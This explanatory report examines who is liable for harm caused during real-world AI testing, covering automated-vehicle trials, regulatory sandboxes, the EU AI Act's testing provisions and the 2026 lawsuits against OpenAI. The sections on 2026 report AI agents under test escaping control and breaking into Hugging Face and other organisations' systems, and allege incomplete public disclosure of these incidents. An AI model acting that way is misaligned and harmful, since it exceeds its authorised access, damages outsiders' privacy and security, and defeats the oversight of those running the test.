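# Who is liable for harm caused while AI systems are being tested in the real world

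## What is a live test, and what can liability for it mean?

A live test is a trial of an AI system on real people, property, roads or computer networks before the system's general release. Vehicle companies test automated vehicles in city traffic, banks test software that advises customers, and AI companies test new versions of chatbots. Some people who encounter the system have agreed to take part, but others have not, and a cyclist who shares a street with an automated van may not know that a test is under way. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Who is liable during a live test depends on the country, and the EU, Russia, the UK and Singapore each have rules that affect this.

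Developers run live tests because laboratory results don't fully predict how a system will perform in real use. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran a month of trials in which officials used AI models to search government code for security flaws. The centre tested outside the laboratory because, according to its *When AI Leaves the Lab*, tests in artificial environments reveal only a limited amount about real use, and a model with a high benchmark score may still fail to find and fix real flaws.

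### From the laboratory to general release

A laboratory test keeps the system away from anyone it could hurt. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had OpenAI's models try to break into a simulated company network, or cyber range, that it had built for the test (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 1 December 2026). Breaking into a cyber range harms nobody, but this protection depends on how well the range is isolated. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave models open internet access during a similar exercise in July 2026, and some of them acted against real people and organisations, although it found no resulting harm.

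The UK Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) for automated vehicle trials recommends that companies start with bench tests and simulation, move to a closed track or private road, and only then test in public.

Once the system reaches the public, tests differ mainly in whether a regulator supervises them. A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises a time-limited test, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, launched the first under that name in 2015, and governments have since copied the model for many other technologies. Regulators usually admit between four and twenty organisations at a time, for three months to two years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*. One supervised live test, which began in April 2026, is still in progress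 as of December and will finish at the end of the year. Eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, are testing AI for uses that range from credit-score advice to software agents that make payments (FCA, 2026). The FCA's call for applications (2026) restricted the scheme to firms with a mature prototype and plans to deploy it soon, so the systems being tested are close to release.

The Interoperable Europe Academy (2025), an EU training programme for officials, distinguishes sandboxes from "testbeds" and "living labs". Engineers use testbeds to try out a product's technical performance, typically without the regulator's involvement, while citizens in living labs help to design a service in the place where they will use it. For someone who is harmed, the label matters less than whether an authority has agreed to relax any rules, because the ordinary law applies in full if none has.

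Much testing of consumer software happens with no regulator involved. In April 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It ran its own laboratory evaluations and then an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version, to compare their reactions with everyone else's. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the users in the trial seemed to like the update, and the company released it even though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

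That was the full release, completed on 25 April. The updated model flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. The trial had exposed few people to the fault but had not revealed it, because OpenAI was not measuring flattery. A live test limits harm after release only if the company running it checks for the fault that would cause the harm.

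### The people involved

Suppose a delivery company tries out an automated van on a public street and the van hits a cyclist. The developer is the firm that wrote the driving software. The delivery company operates the test, choosing the route, the hours and the staff, and may also be the developer. A safety operator watches the van, from the driver's seat or from a desk elsewhere, and is meant to step in when the system makes a mistake. A passenger who signed up for the trial is an enrolled participant. The cyclist is a third party, meaning a person or organisation that is harmed by the test but is not the developer, the operator or an enrolled participant. The company's insurer will probably become involved after the collision, and so will the supervising regulator if the test ran under a scheme.

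The safety operator and the trial's organiser have overlapping responsibilities. The 2023 edition of the Department for Transport's code makes the operator responsible for the safe operation of the vehicle at all times, including when the software is driving. It makes the organiser responsible for the safety of the trial, which includes training the operator and guarding against fatigue. The department revised the code in June 2026, partly to simplify its requirements for safety drivers, according to the update history of *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). The cyclist may therefore have a complaint against the operator for failing to brake and another against the company for using a tired or poorly trained operator. In many legal systems an employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so in practice the cyclist would do better to sue the company.

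Some live tests outside transport also use safety operators. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* says that in some of the earliest sandbox tests, a qualified financial adviser checked the advice that software had produced for customers. Other live tests have no safety operator. UK government guidance for the emergency services covers pilot vehicles that run without a safety driver, under a scheme separate from ordinary trials. If such a vehicle hits someone, the victim cannot blame an inattentive driver and has to look for a mistake in the software or in the decision to send the vehicle out.

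The regulator's own liability is the least settled. The FCA gives each firm in its sandbox a case manager and may offer an "informal steer" on how its rules apply, but firms follow that steer at their own risk. In *Who Foots the Bill?*, Ha-Chi Tran (2025) argues that a state which designs and supervises a test helps to create the risk and should share the cost of the harm. But Tran compares five existing schemes, from the EU, the UK, Utah, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, and finds that only Utah's expressly addresses the state's liability, which it excludes.

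### What a test law can relax

A government that wants to make testing easier can relax the rules the system must meet, such as a licence requirement or a technical standard. It can promise not to fine or prosecute a company that breaks a rule during the test. It can also release the company from its duty to compensate the people it harms. Any of these might be called an exemption, but only the last directly deprives victims of compensation.

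The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) treats regulatory relief separately from a firm's liability to consumers, as its *Regulatory Sandbox* explains. The FCA can waive or modify its own rules for a test, but it cannot waive national or international law. Where neither a waiver nor individual guidance will do, it can issue a "no enforcement action" letter. The letter covers only the FCA's own disciplinary action, lasts only as long as the test, and does not limit what the firm owes to consumers. A firm could therefore break a rule without being disciplined by the FCA and still have to compensate a customer who lost money as a result. Some sandboxes do not relax any rules. France's data-protection authority, for example, advises participants but keeps every legal constraint in force.

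There is good reason to treat compensation separately from fines. The state can choose to forgo a fine because it would receive the money, but compensation belongs to the victim, whom nobody consulted about the test. If a law released the delivery company from paying the cyclist, the cyclist would bear part of the cost of developing automated vans, unless a public fund or someone else paid instead.

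Most schemes follow this. *Accountability and Liability in AI-Related Financial Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) compares the EU, the UK, Singapore, Norway and Hungary and concludes that sandboxes generally do not shield firms from liability. They add duties during the test, such as keeping records, informing users and monitoring the system, and leave the ordinary rules on compensation in place. The comparison relies on published laws and guidance, and regulators keep many of the conditions they set for individual firms confidential, so it describes the frameworks better than it describes particular tests. Tran similarly finds that four of the five schemes surveyed leave firms liable, while the Brazilian one is unclear. The EU provision covers damage to third parties, but the British and Saudi ones refer to consumers or customers, which leaves out bystanders such as a passing cyclist. This probably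 matters little in the British case, because the FCA cannot waive the general law under which a bystander would sue.

Relaxed rules can still weaken a claim indirectly. A victim often shows that a company was careless by pointing to a safety rule it broke. Tran argues that if the regulator has suspended that rule for the test, the victim loses the benchmark, and a court may also take the regulator's leniency as a sign that the company behaved acceptably. The concern is fair, but how serious it is depends on how much weight a court gives to the regulator's rules. A court can ask what a careful company would have done whether or not a rule was in force, and official guidance can encourage it to do so. Under the Department for Transport's code, failing to follow the guidance may count against a company in legal proceedings, but following it does not guarantee immunity.

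### What a victim must prove

Fault liability is a duty to pay for harm caused by carelessness or intent. The cyclist would have to prove an injury, show that the company or its safety operator took less care than the law requires, and show that this failure caused the injury. Proving the lack of care is usually the hardest part. It is easier if the operator was inattentive, because a court knows what attentive driving looks like. If the software misjudged the cyclist's path, the cyclist has to show that a careful developer would have found the problem or that a careful company would have kept the van off that street. This can be difficult because even the engineers may be unable to explain why a complex model produced a given output.

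The company also holds most of the evidence, which is why data recorders matter in a test. The Department for Transport expects trial vehicles to carry recorders that can establish, at a minimum, who or what was in control, and suggests they capture at least 30 seconds before an incident and 15 seconds after it. These recordings can establish whether the human or the software was driving, but not whether the software was good enough to be on the road.

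Under strict liability, the company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The cyclist must prove the injury and that the van caused it, but not that the company was careless. Legislators usually reserve strict liability for particular things or activities that they regard as dangerous, so a victim must also show that the case falls within one of those categories. The rule suits people hurt in experiments, because they are badly placed to investigate how a company prepared. Critics, whose case appears in The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* (2023), fear that it would amount to a ban on developing high-risk systems.

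Product liability is a manufacturer's duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product, again without proof of carelessness. The cyclist must prove the injury, a defect in the van or its software, and a causal link between them. Broadly, a product is defective when it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The court assesses the product's condition, so a manufacturer with excellent procedures can still lose. Opaque software is a problem here too, because a victim who cannot see how it reached its decision may struggle to tell a defect from an unavoidable accident.

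Product liability is hard to apply to tests for two further reasons. Many duties in product law begin when a company first supplies a product or puts it into use, and a test normally comes before that. Some laws also give manufacturers a development-risk defence, which frees them from paying if the state of knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Companies run tests to find defects they do not yet know about.

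Each of these routes requires proof of causation. That is often simple for a collision, but a person denied a loan because of an experimental credit model would have to show that an ordinary lender would have approved it. An enrolled participant may also have a claim for breach of contract if the company promised a certain standard of service or safety. However, the contract can limit what the company owes. The cyclist has no contract to enforce and has not agreed to any such limit.

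### Whether the money is there

Liability rules determine who owes the victim compensation, but they don't ensure that the debtor can pay. A young company with one prototype and little cash may be unable to meet a large award. Compulsory insurance addresses this problem. In the UK, the Department for Transport does not require a permit or surety bond (a financial guarantee lodged in advance) for an ordinary vehicle trial, but under motor insurance law, a company that tests on public roads without insurance for harm to third parties commits an offence. Regulators can also require firms to hold extra capital, as the FCA did with some firms in its first sandbox groups.

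An ordinary liability policy pays only what the insured person owes. If the cyclist has to prove carelessness and cannot, the delivery company owes nothing and its insurer pays nothing, however generous the policy. The cyclist can also win in court and still collect nothing, if the company has neither insurance nor assets. A motor policy covers only harm from the use of a vehicle, so it does not help someone harmed by a chatbot trial.

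If the delivery company's insurer compensates the cyclist and later finds that the driving software was at fault, it may be able to recover the money from the developer. The cyclist then has the money while the two firms and their insurers argue over who should finally bear the loss.

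## Who has been made to answer when a test hurt outsiders?

The best-known cases, from the United States, are two accidents with automated vehicles, in 2018 and 2023, and a series of AI tests that went wrong in 2026. They affected people or organisations that had not agreed to take part. After the vehicle accidents, the companies settled privately with the victim or her family, and no court decided whether either company was liable. The main lawsuits over the 2026 tests are at an early stage, and the company at the centre of them, Hugging Face, is not a plaintiff.

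### Uber in Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. It was the first known pedestrian death involving an automated test vehicle. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel but did not brake in time.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, Uber's poor supervision of its operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing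 away from a crosswalk. Federal law bars litigants from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in a claim for damages, so these conclusions could not determine who was liable.

Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator, Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

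Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on undisclosed terms within two weeks of her death, so no court had to decide whether Uber had supervised Vasquez carelessly or whether its software was defective. Vasquez's plea ended the criminal case before a jury could compare her conduct with the company's. Her inattention was the easier failing to prosecute, but she had no control over Uber's decisions to cut the crew from two operators to one some months before the crash and to switch off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

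### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

At the time of the accident, Cruise was running something closer to a commercial service than a test. Two months earlier, California's utilities commission had allowed it to charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour. But Cruise also held a permit for driverless testing, and the state's motor vehicle department suspended both permits after the accident. The case is still relevant to tests because it shows what happens when there is no safety operator to blame.

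Prosecutors charged Cruise with filing a false report to the federal road safety regulator, because the report left out the dragging. They brought no charge over the injury itself. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing the false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and in return prosecutors deferred the case. It had already agreed to pay the road safety regulator $1.5 million and the utilities commission $112,500. All three payments, about $2.1 million in total, were penalties for what Cruise had told or failed to tell the authorities.

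Press reports put the injured woman's settlement with Cruise at between $8 million and $12 million, although Cruise did not publish the figure. Because the case settled, no jury had to decide how to divide responsibility between Cruise and the human driver who caused the first impact, or whether pulling over with a person under the car was a defect in the software.

### Tests that reached outside organisations, 2026

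In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI models under test had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission (Tucker 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Associated Press). None of the companies had planned to test the models outside the laboratory, so no regulator had agreed conditions with the companies for dealing with outsiders, and anyone harmed has to rely on the ordinary law.

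Both lawsuits described below focus on one incident. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little human direction, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or hosted applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

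Other organisations may have claims too. OpenAI has warned dozens of them that its agents entered their systems, and California alleges that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Nobody was physically hurt. The likely losses are the cost of investigating the intrusions and securing the systems, and the loss of privacy for the people in the records. These losses are harder to value than an injury. Unlike the vehicle cases, these claims also raise the question of whether a company is responsible for an act that none of its staff ordered. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

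### The nonprofit's claim under California's hacking law

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It accuses the company of violating section 502 of California's Penal Code, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which prohibits knowingly and without permission accessing a computer system or causing someone else to access it. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used Hugging Face's data.

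The state's hacking law lets the owner or lessee of the computer sue for compensation, but LASST is neither, so it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over business practices that break another law. The Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that are unfair in themselves, and LASST separately argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by avoiding the cost of safe testing and leaving other people to deal with the harm (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

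Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a company sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" to the plaintiff. OpenAI therefore could not use the defense that its agents, and not the company, broke into Hugging Face. Legislators passed the section, also known as AB 316, after warnings that AI could act outside human control, according to LASST's filing.

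Section 1714.46 stops a company from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously, but it does not create a right to sue. A plaintiff still has to prove every part of some other claim, and the company can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. In LASST's case, the hard part is proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI can accept full responsibility for what its agents did and still deny that anyone at the company knew the agents were entering Hugging Face's systems. That denial does not rely on the AI's autonomy, so the section probably does not prevent it.

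LASST tries to establish knowledge in two ways, alleging that the agents themselves acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". To accept the allegation about the agents, a court would have to treat a computer program as having knowledge and then attribute that knowledge to the company, which would be a large step. Willful blindness is a more conventional argument, and means that a person strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it.

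According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised part of its test environment offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. LASST also alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards that normally stop its models attempting high-risk cyber activity. If true, these allegations are good evidence that OpenAI was careless, but weaker evidence that anyone there knew about or suspected an attack on another company. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

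LASST must also show that it has the right to sue. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST relies on the dozens of hours its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, provided that it would have spent them even without the lawsuit. This helps LASST, but OpenAI may respond that explaining an incident to the public is such a group's ordinary work. Section 1714.46 raises a similar difficulty, since it refers to harm the AI allegedly caused "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems rather than LASST's.

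LASST does not seek damages. It asks for its legal fees and a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. The law already forbids this, so the order would add less than it might seem to. If OpenAI is right that it did not know what was happening in July, the order would not have covered the attack. LASST also wants an order against unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, and that order could cover careless testing.

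An OpenAI spokesperson called the Hugging Face incident "serious" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

### California's claim for public nuisance and unfair competition

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November 2026. The state does not have to show that it lost money, a requirement that could end LASST's case. Bonta's case is also about OpenAI's testing as a whole. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, he also alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Losing control of an agent does not always harm an outsider, and one of the incidents Bonta describes affected OpenAI's own systems.

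In the California Office of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If he can prove that these assurances were misleading, he does not need to show that OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face as it happened. This may be the easier part of the case to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

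The other claim is public nuisance, which means interfering with a right shared by a community or a large number of people. Governments have traditionally used it against problems like polluted water and blocked roads. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens anyone who relies on a connected computer, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. He has a California precedent for applying nuisance law to a company's products. State courts ordered lead paint manufacturers to pay for removing the hazard from homes because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. The manufacturers settled for $305 million in 2019.

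The comparison with lead paint is limited because the paint was already in people's homes, whereas OpenAI's agents have so far entered only the systems of particular organisations, and much of the danger to the wider public lies in future tests. Barmann (2026) notes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state refers to fears of agents interfering with power grids and hospital systems. The court will have to decide how much a nuisance claim can depend on the risk of future harm.

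OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to steps the company has taken since July, including stronger safeguards and the publication of technical and independent reports, according to KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Three of OpenAI's competitors disclosed similar incidents, which gives his reply some factual support. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many of the leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. But pointing to other labs is a weak legal defence, because a court can treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but can also find that a whole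 industry has been careless.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. The total would be $400,000 if it counted each of 80 incidents once for each defendant, but could be far higher if it counted misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because it counted the company's deceptive communications individually.

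Little of this money would go to the organisations that the agents entered. Civil penalties go to public funds. Restitution returns money to the people a defendant obtained it from, which could include OpenAI's customers but not a company whose loss was the cost of responding to an attack. Barmann writes that the state is also seeking monetary damages, but the title of the complaint does not list them. When Bonta announced the case, he argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments" (California Office of the Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The remedies he seeks might reduce that cost in future but would not repay what organisations have already spent.

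Bonta's complaint is the latest step in his case, and no ruling in either lawsuit had become public by early December. Other plaintiffs are also asking courts to restrict development. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and asked a court on 28 September to stop it from developing models without independent oversight. In November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other companies to try to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*.

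### Why federal hacking law fits poorly

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law, for people who break into computers. Its offences depend on what the offender knew or intended, so a prosecutor would need to show that someone at the company meant the agents to enter another organisation's system, or at least knew they were doing so. In public accounts of the 2026 incidents, the companies describe the intrusions as unintended results of testing.

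Former Justice Department officials disagree about whether a prosecution is possible. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the department has laws it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". He said that if an agent escaped and caused substantial damage to other companies, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the developer. Kiran Raj, a former senior official who specialises in cybersecurity law, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to argue that any of these companies intended the intrusions. Even if an agent acts intentionally in some sense, he expects prosecutors would struggle to attribute that intention to the company.

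The wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act favours Raj's argument. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but only if the offender first accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation. A company that tested recklessly without intending any access would not have committed that offence. Zweiback's argument would be stronger if investigators found that employees had noticed an intrusion and let the test continue, because the company could no longer call the access accidental.

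The federal government has shown little interest in prosecuting the developers. In September, FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime. Attorney General Todd Blanche has been less specific, promising to investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". When Tucker's article appeared on 24 September, the FBI had not announced an investigation into any of the incidents.

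The vehicle cases suggest that criminal liability is more likely to arise when an individual makes a mistake that is easy to describe or a company misleads a regulator. Arizona prosecuted the safety operator, and federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving the road safety regulator a false account. If an AI company's tests have no equivalent of a safety operator, prosecutors have no obvious individual to charge. But the company could still commit an offence by misleading investigators, whatever it intended during the test.

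### What it means that Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face has not publicly claimed compensation from OpenAI and is not a party to LASST's case. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was taking no action. He attributed Hugging Face's inaction to "structural reasons", but Bot Mutiny does not report what he thinks they are. Hugging Face and OpenAI may have reached a private arrangement, as Uber and Cruise did with the people they harmed, but neither has announced one.

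Without Hugging Face as a plaintiff, the courts will probably not put a value on its losses. A judge could find that LASST lacks the right to sue and dismiss its case before considering whether OpenAI broke the hacking law. If either case succeeds, it may change how OpenAI runs its tests and help later plaintiffs, but it will not establish what a developer owes an organisation its models have broken into.

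Hugging Face would also meet obstacles if it sued. As the owner of the computers, it could claim compensation under California's hacking law, including the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruders had altered anything. It could also bring a civil claim under the federal hacking law if its losses were large enough. But it would have to prove that the access was knowing under the state law and intentional under the federal one. The federal law also expressly bars claims for negligent software design.

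Hugging Face could avoid the question of intent by suing for negligence, which requires only carelessness. But California courts usually do not award negligence damages for purely financial losses. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that lost income when a leak from a gas storage site drove residents out of the area, because the leak had not injured the businesses' owners or damaged their property. OpenAI could argue that the cost of investigating an intrusion is the same kind of loss, unless the agents damaged Hugging Face's data or equipment. The customers whose five datasets the agents accessed could meet the same objection, and they would first have to show that the access caused them a loss.

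## What does the EU AI Act say about damage during testing?

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the company running a test is liable for damage the test causes. Other EU laws and the law of each member state determine when the company must pay compensation and how much. The AI Act itself covers whether the test may go ahead, on what conditions, and when an authority can fine the company.

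The Act's testing rules apply to "providers", the companies that develop an AI system and release it under their own name, and to "prospective providers", which have not released it yet. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. A company that wants to test a high-risk system on real people can join a regulatory sandbox (Article 57) or test in real-world conditions without one (Article 60).

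### Liability and fines in a sandbox

Under Article 57(12), participants in AI regulatory sandboxes "shall remain liable under applicable Union and national liability law" for damage their experiments cause to third parties. The current text is in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

Suppose a company in a sandbox tests software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and the software puts a caller with a heart attack at the back of the queue. Article 57(12) does not create a claim, so the caller would have to sue under the ordinary law. The word "applicable" refers to that law, which may require proof that the company was careless. The word "remain" means that the sandbox does not take away any claim the caller would otherwise have had. A member state that released sandbox participants from liability would probably breach the Act.

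Under the same paragraph, authorities may not impose administrative fines on a participating company for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and terms it agreed with the authority and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to another law, such as data-protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on how to comply.

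A participant that does everything the authority asks can still lose a lawsuit. A court might treat its cooperation as evidence of care, but Article 57(12) does not require this. That paragraph protects participants only from administrative fines, so a prosecutor could still bring charges over a death. The authority can still suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, if the participant cannot effectively reduce a serious risk.

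The liability rule covers both providers and "prospective providers", but the protection from fines refers only to prospective providers. Read literally, this leaves a company open to fines if it has already released its system and joins the sandbox to test a major change. This may be a drafting mistake, since nothing else in the article suggests a reason to treat such a company worse.

Article 57(12) does not mention deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. The ambulance service that used the call-ranking software would be a deployer, so its liability depends entirely on ordinary law, which the sandbox does not change.

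Tran is concerned that victims lose a benchmark when a regulator relaxes a rule. This is less serious under the AI Act than in some other sandboxes, because Article 57(12) prevents the fine but does not suspend the rule, so the caller can still point to a breach. However, most duties for high-risk systems begin at release, so the company may have few rules to break during a test.

Evidence may be harder to get. When a project ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what the test found. The report could be valuable to the caller, but it becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree.

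Article 59 lets certain public-interest projects in the sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, as long as the processing does not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) calls this condition "particularly challenging". The condition would rule out many live tests that relied on such data, because live tests are usually meant to show how the system's decisions work on real people.

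### Testing outside a sandbox

A company that tests under Article 60 needs approval but gets no continuing guidance from a regulator. It must send a plan covering the test's aims, methods, location, population and duration to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with EU rules. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved where national law allows approval by silence, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. A test can therefore begin without any official having examined it. It may last up to six months, and the company can extend it for another six by notifying the authority.

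Article 61 requires the company to obtain informed consent from test subjects before they take part. The company must tell them the test's aims, its expected length and any inconvenience it may cause, and that they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible. In that case the test must have no negative effect on the subjects, and the organisers must delete their data afterwards.

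The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, so a passer-by is not a subject. The company running the test does not have to get a passer-by's consent or tell them about the risk.

If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it to the authority. It must also reduce the danger immediately, or else suspend or end the test. The authority can inspect without notice, and under Article 76 it can stop the test or order changes to it. It may act on information from any third party, so anyone harmed can ask it to intervene. This may protect other people but does not compensate the person harmed.

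Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This helps a loan applicant, because staff can reconsider a refusal. But it doesn't help if the applicant has already lost a house purchase, and it can't undo a physical injury.

Article 60(9) makes the provider liable under the applicable EU and national law for any damage caused during the test. Unlike Article 57(12), it is not limited to damage to third parties, so it also covers the people who enrolled. Anyone harmed still needs a basis for their claim in some other law. Article 60 does not promise any relief from fines, so a company testing outside a sandbox is at greater risk of being fined than one testing inside.

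The Act does not define testing in real-world conditions as placing a system on the market or putting it into service, provided that the company meets all the conditions in Article 57 or 60. If it does not, an authority could also argue that the company has put a high-risk system into service without the required checks. That argument will become stronger as more of the Act's duties begin to apply. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

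### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendments changed the deadlines and the range of products that companies can test, but the wording of Article 57(12) is identical to the earlier version in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VI*.

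The deadline for each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Until then, some countries may have no sandbox to which Article 57(12) could apply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, may now also set up an EU-level sandbox. It would be open to certain AI systems that the office supervises, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

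Article 60 used to cover only the high-risk uses listed in one annex to the Act, such as recruitment, credit and policing. It now also covers AI in many regulated products, including medical devices and lifts.

Cars, aircraft and trains have a separate rule, the new Article 60a. Member states can choose whether to allow real-world tests of these products, and a state that allows them must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 60a AI Act*). The company and the authority must agree on the test plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. The framework must include most of Article 60's conditions, among them consent, incident reporting and the liability clause. It can omit the requirement that decisions be reversible, which makes sense because a collision cannot be reversed.

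The liability clause in Article 60(9), applied through a national framework, is therefore more likely to cover the cyclist hit by the delivery company's automated van than the sandbox clause in Article 57(12). The sandbox rules apply to vehicles only to the extent that EU vehicle law has adopted the Act's high-risk requirements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The difference matters little to the cyclist in practice, because both clauses leave liability to the ordinary law on road accidents.

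### Whether participants must be insured

Neither Article 57 nor Article 60 requires a company to insure against the damage it might cause. The Commission could have addressed this in its detailed rules for sandboxes, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, adopted on 10 November 2026, because the Act required it to set the terms and conditions for participants. The regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, cover fees, selection, confidentiality and exit reports at length but do not mention liability or insurance (Europalov, *KI-forordningen*, 2026).

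The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) did not include insurance in its general terms of participation either. It required a participant with no office in the EU to appoint a representative "who can be held responsible and liable" for its participation. That might give a victim someone to sue inside the EU, but the draft did not specify whether the representative would answer to victims or only to the authority.

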